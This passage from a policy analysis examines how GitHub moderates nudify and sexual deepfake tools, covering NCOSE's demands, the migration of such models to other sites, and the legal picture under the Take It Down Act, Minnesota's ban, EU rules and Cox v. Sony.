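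GitHub temporarily suspended a general-purpose tool with a huge number of users because of a few links, which its staff had no way to block separately. Removing the links did not change what the software could do, but restoring it afterwards was consistent with the policy GitHub later adopted. NCOSE considers the outcome far too lenient. It says the banned links remained accessible through GitHub, and it cites a June 2023 BBC investigation which found that people had used the same interface to make child sexual abuse images for sale.

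The erotic game developers mentioned earlier received less explanation, and their work apparently had a weaker connection to any real victim. Developers told 404 Media that some 80 to 90 repositories containing work by 40 to 50 people had been taken down, many of them in late November and early December. Most of the known cases involved modifications for games by Illusion, a Japanese studio that has since closed. One banned account held more than 40 repositories by over 30 contributors, so banning one account holder also removed many other people's work.

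Those numbers are the community's estimate, and GitHub didn't say which rule it applied. The obscenity rule seems more likely than the AI rule, because the projects modified games with fictional characters. The episode shows that GitHub can remove more repositories in a few weeks than the number of nudify tools NCOSE counted on the whole site, without outsiders knowing why.

### Did the supply move elsewhere?

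Other sites have a large supply of such tools. Hawkins and colleagues (2025) identified nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site where users share image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the models targeted identifiable women, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The women ranged from world-famous celebrities to social media users with small followings. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures of the person.

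The download figure doesn't measure how many fake nudes people made, because someone can download a model and never use it, or use one model to make thousands of images. Not every model of an actress is for pornography, although many carried tags such as "porn" or "nude", which strongly suggest that they were.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models of all kinds, has a similar problem. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested nine of the site's top image tools in 2026 and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group, since 3% of nine is less than one tool. The test is strong evidence about the leading tools, which matter most because people use them most, but weaker evidence about the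 rest of the site. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) goes beyond this result when it says that "the majority of its models" would make such images.

These findings show where the tools are now, but not that GitHub's rule moved them there. To show that, someone would have to trace projects that left GitHub after May 2024 and reappeared on another site, or at least find that uploads elsewhere jumped at about that time. The downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted began in 2022, well before the rule. Civitai and Hugging Face are built for sharing trained models, while GitHub is built for code, so the models would probably have ended up on those two sites anyway.

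Closing one source has not noticeably reduced demand for the others. Five months after MrDeepFakes disappeared, ten of the leading nudify websites had more than 10 million visits in one month, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One of the best known had about double its average monthly visits from before the closure. Its users needed a photo and an internet connection but no code.

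## What does a code host owe when others misuse the code?

As of December 2026, US law requires little of GitHub when its users upload tools for making sexual deepfakes. Most of the relevant legislation covers images rather than tools, and a federal appeals court has paused Minnesota's ban on the tools. GitHub is therefore mostly free to decide whether to host them. Its arguments for keeping code public are good reasons to host general-purpose software, but they give little support for hosting software built to undress people in photos.

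### GitHub's reasons for keeping code public

When GitHub proposed the AI rule in April 2024, it wrote that "there is always some educational value to sharing code." It wanted people to research synthetic media in public, as they do with exploits.

Deepfake tools differ from exploit code in how well others can limit the harm. After someone publishes an exploit, the software's maker can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it, but no similar fix protects people whose photographs are turned into fake nudes. Deepfake detectors help websites find and remove these images. Developers need fakes to train the detectors, but they can make many of them with the general-purpose tools that GitHub allows. Detection also doesn't prevent all the harm, because a fake nude can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it's fake.

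Tucker and colleagues also stress the damage that removing code can do to other software. They all worked at GitHub, as a policy manager, an online safety lawyer and the director of trust and safety, so they know the subject well but have an interest in defending the company. They cite a survey of 1,067 commercial codebases, 96% of which contained open-source components. Their main example of a bad removal is youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub took it down in 2020 after a complaint from the US recording industry, then restored it after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained how it worked and the maintainer dealt with some disputed test examples.

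This is a good reason to be careful with components that other programs need, but it matters much less for a nudify tool, which people mostly run as a finished program. GitHub has also accepted disruption when the danger was serious enough. In 2024 it disabled xz, a compression library widely used on Linux, after an engineer found a backdoor hidden in it.

GitHub (2024) made a broader case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was considering whether to restrict open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. GitHub said the evidence did not justify restrictions, and it wanted officials to consider only the harm open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models, books and search engines. It conceded that malicious users might prefer open models, since developers can build them into systems without the usual filters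 and monitoring. But it argued that wide access also makes society more resilient, because people learn what the technology can do. This argument is more persuasive for fake news than for fake nudes, which can do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

In March 2024, GitHub also assured the agency that its existing policies "would not permit" a model modified for malicious ends. The AI rule did not exist yet, and the malware rule covered only technical harms. A week later, NCOSE wrote to GitHub that the DeepNude code was still on the site.

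### What NCOSE wants GitHub to do

NCOSE made five demands in that letter:

- ban public and private repositories dedicated to software for sexual deepfakes, nudifying or AI-generated pornography, and stop people from copying them
- ban repositories for collecting pornography and other explicit images in bulk from websites
- moderate projects and discussion forums proactively
- make the repositories of middle and high school students private by default
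- add parental controls, teacher controls and age limits

The first demand goes well beyond non-consensual imagery, since it would cover even a program that draws only invented adults. Enforcing it in private repositories would mean inspecting code that businesses pay GitHub to keep confidential. The measures for students might have helped the 15-year-old boy whom NCOSE found publishing nudify code, but they would do little for the people whose photos are altered.

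The demand for proactive moderation is more reasonable. GitHub's staff fairly object to automatic filters because unrelated programs often contain the same code, so a filter would wrongly flag many of them. As Tucker and colleagues recount, GitHub campaigned against a European proposal for copyright filters in 2018 and won an exemption for open-source platforms.

GitHub could look for nudify tools without filtering every upload. NCOSE's campaign page indicates that its count of 68 repositories came from searching for a single word. A reviewer could read that many READMEs in a day or two. Owners might respond by avoiding obvious words, but that would also make the tools harder to find for the people who want them. GitHub already scans for known images of child sexual abuse, so it does not object to proactive searches in principle.

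NCOSE also blames GitHub for making these projects popular. In February 2024, its researchers found a copy of DeepNude among the top three repositories tagged "deepfakes". Tucker and colleagues answer that GitHub, unlike social media companies, doesn't sell advertising and so has no financial reason to promote divisive content. That is true, but GitHub's search still lets users sort projects by popularity. GitHub told the US government that the wide availability of models was "a function of discovery, governed by online platforms". If so, a host has some responsibility for what it helps people find.

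NCOSE responded to GitHub's warning about dependent software by saying that a removal could also spare countless victims. For dedicated nudify tools, NCOSE's argument is stronger than GitHub's. But NCOSE overreaches when it claims, without giving a source, that the "vast majority" of deepfakes and nudify apps originate on GitHub.

### How contributors to a deepfake project saw their responsibility

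For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved with an open-source deepfake program on GitHub. Some developed or tested it, while others moderated its forums, helped users or used it themselves. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly rejected non-consensual uses. All eleven were men who volunteered after a project leader shared the invitation, so they may have been more scrupulous than most people who make such software.

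Even so, many of them felt they could do little about misuse. They pointed to the project's license, which lets anyone run the program for any purpose, a principle free-software advocates call "Freedom 0". Widder and colleagues note that the project's leaders had chosen that license themselves. Contributors also argued that someone else would build the same thing anyway, and that a tool's maker isn't to blame for how people use it, with one comparing himself to a paint manufacturer.

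The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography but decided that users would remove it. One feared a filter would drive people to a fork with no ethical rules. Another participant disagreed, saying that people who wanted to make abusive pornography usually didn't care how the software worked and "just want the end result", so built-in limits would stop many of them, though not skilled programmers.

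The leaders refused to help anyone who asked about making pornography, and they banned some of those people. This worked only if users admitted what they were doing. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, but he tried not to look at those details because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs.

GitHub's pressure changed the project's behavior more than the contributors' fatalism would suggest, even though GitHub took down no code. GitHub had required people to log in to view the project, and to get that requirement lifted, a leader removed pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct. He said the project's public statements on ethics were also a response to being blocked on GitHub and dropped from Google's results.

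The leaders thought it unfair that a rival project, which sent users to a porn site for help, apparently hadn't faced the same treatment. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, similarly contrast GitHub's swift removal of DeepNude copies with its handling of a face-swapping project. Widder and colleagues recommended that platforms publish rules on later uses of software and enforce them consistently. GitHub published its rule two years later, though outsiders still can't check how consistently the company applies it.

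### Should GitHub be the judge?

Several developers in GitHub's 2024 thread disliked the idea of GitHub deciding what a tool is for. Limdingwen thought governments should decide this, given the company's global influence.

Governments have some advantages in setting these rules, because legislators can debate them in public and people can challenge them in court. But nearly seven years passed between DeepNude's release and Minnesota's law, and in the meantime GitHub had to decide whether to remove reported tools or leave them online.

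The judgment is also easy in many cases, such as a project that advertises itself for undressing classmates. In harder cases, GitHub can ask for changes before removing a project. Tucker and colleagues say that after the AI rule took effect, GitHub removed some projects specifically oriented toward non-consensual imagery or disinformation and let other owners revise theirs. They give no numbers and name no projects, so readers can't tell how well the reviewers judged.

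### Are removals futile?

Developers often argue, with some reason, that removing code is pointless because people will already have copied it. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees recalled that GitHub's removal of a downloading tool had only spread its code more widely.

In comments to the US government, GitHub described a small group of people who can retrain a model for malicious purposes, a larger group with the programming skills to run one, and a far larger group who can use a finished app. The risk depends partly on how many people can misuse the technology. GitHub concluded that apps and services for generating deepfakes "warrant close policy scrutiny" because they make misuse much easier.

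The same reasoning applies to a repository. An expert who has saved a nudify tool will still have it after GitHub takes it down, but someone who needs an installer and clear instructions may give up. Even a delay can spare some people from harm, which is worthwhile when the tool has no good use.

Most people without technical skills can now use a nudify website. Its operator needs only one copy of the code to serve millions of visitors, and probably has the skill to find it outside GitHub. GitHub's removals therefore mainly affect people who can follow instructions to run the software on their own computers but couldn't write it. Nobody seems to know how many such people there are. Removing a dedicated nudify tool does so little harm to legitimate use that it is worthwhile even if this group is small, but that argument doesn't extend to a general image generator with a great many harmless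 users.

GitHub also now deals more directly with the people who use AI models. In March 2024, it told the government that it did not make open models directly usable on its site. By September, Tucker and colleagues noted that GitHub had recently added features for running them. A company that runs a model for its users can block requests and outputs, which it can't do once they have downloaded the code.

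### What US law says about images

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

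The removal duty applies to sites that mainly provide a forum for content from their users. That probably includes GitHub, although the law's examples include messages, videos and games but not code. If a nudify tool's README showed a fake nude of a real woman, she could demand that GitHub remove it. GitHub would have to disable the whole repository unless the owner deleted the picture in time. If the owner did delete it, this law wouldn't require GitHub to take down the tool, because the law covers publishing images, not distributing software.

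Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives GitHub broad protection. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It would probably defeat most civil suits that blamed GitHub for code in someone else's repository. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or protect material that GitHub creates itself. Section 230 also shields services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so GitHub can't reasonably say that the law discourages it from enforcing its rules.

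### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota went further in May 2026 with the first state ban on nudify technology. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users "access, download or use" it to nudify an image, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*. Victims can sue for damages, and companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use (MPR News, 2026).

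It's unclear whether Minnesota's law covers GitHub. GitHub controls a website where people can download nudify software, but they don't use the website to make the image. The more natural reading is that the law covers whoever controls the software, which would be the repository's owner. If Minnesota pursued GitHub, the company would also have a strong defense under Section 230.

*Nudification technology*, a summary for legislators by Davis and Pampuch (2026), explains that the law exempts tools that require substantial skill. The Minnesota Legislature defined this as skill and judgment in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output". DeepFaceLab might qualify, because a convincing face swap takes a lot of work. DeepNude would not, because it needed only a photo and a click. A difficult installation presumably wouldn't count, because it doesn't shape the picture.

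Minnesota's law avoids the question of intent that worried GitHub's developers, but it could cover more software than GitHub's rule does. An ordinary image generator that undresses people in response to a simple prompt might violate the law while complying with the rule.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and image generator, sued on July 27, 2026, arguing that Minnesota's AI nudification ban violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block the law on July 31, the day before it took effect, and again on September 4. The judge found that the public interest favored the state "steeply" and that xAI's wait of almost three months before suing undercut its claim of urgent harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

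On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of how the court will rule. A final ruling might not settle GitHub's position either, because xAI runs an image generator for its customers, while GitHub distributes code that other people wrote, and US courts have sometimes treated code as protected speech.

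### Europe and Britain

European Union negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images under the AI Act. The ban was due to apply from December 2, 2026. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its requirements, but not from its prohibitions, so a developer couldn't escape the ban just by publishing a nudify tool's code.

A host is not necessarily the provider of the systems it carries. GitHub's duties as a host come mainly from a different law, the Digital Services Act. Under it, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content. This is more consistent with GitHub's reliance on complaints than with NCOSE's demand for proactive moderation, although GitHub may still choose to search.

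The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make creating or supplying nudify tools a crime. How the law would affect GitHub depends largely on whether hosting someone else's code counts as supplying it.

### Why *Cox v. Sony* doesn't settle the matter

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that music companies had sued over piracy by its subscribers. Microsoft and GitHub had joined Google, Amazon, Mozilla and Pinterest in a brief arguing that a company should be liable only for "conscious, culpable conduct that substantially assists the infringement". GitHub said it received thousands of faulty copyright notices a month, and that platforms would remove too much if merely knowing about an accusation made them liable.

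On the day of the ruling, GitHub announced that the Court had adopted this standard. A later GitHub post described the decision differently, saying that providers were not automatically liable without evidence of "intent to encourage or materially contribute to infringement". The difference could matter to a host that knowingly helps a harmful project but doesn't want anyone to misuse it.

The *Cox* ruling concerns copyright. A fake nude violates a woman's privacy and dignity whether or not it infringes a copyright, and the copyright in the original photo may belong to the photographer. Legislators can also set stricter duties for intimate images, as Congress did when it required platforms to remove them within 48 hours, regardless of the platforms' intent. Section 230 already protects internet companies from claims over nudify tools, but it doesn't cover copyright claims, which is partly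 why they cared so much about *Cox*.

GitHub can also act more narrowly than Cox could. Cox could stop a customer's piracy only by cutting off a connection that might serve a whole household, while GitHub can read a nudify tool's README and disable that one repository. A court that borrowed the reasoning in *Cox* might still side with GitHub, since failing to remove a tool is not the same as intending its use. But a copyright ruling does not require courts or legislators to apply that standard to sexual deepfakes.
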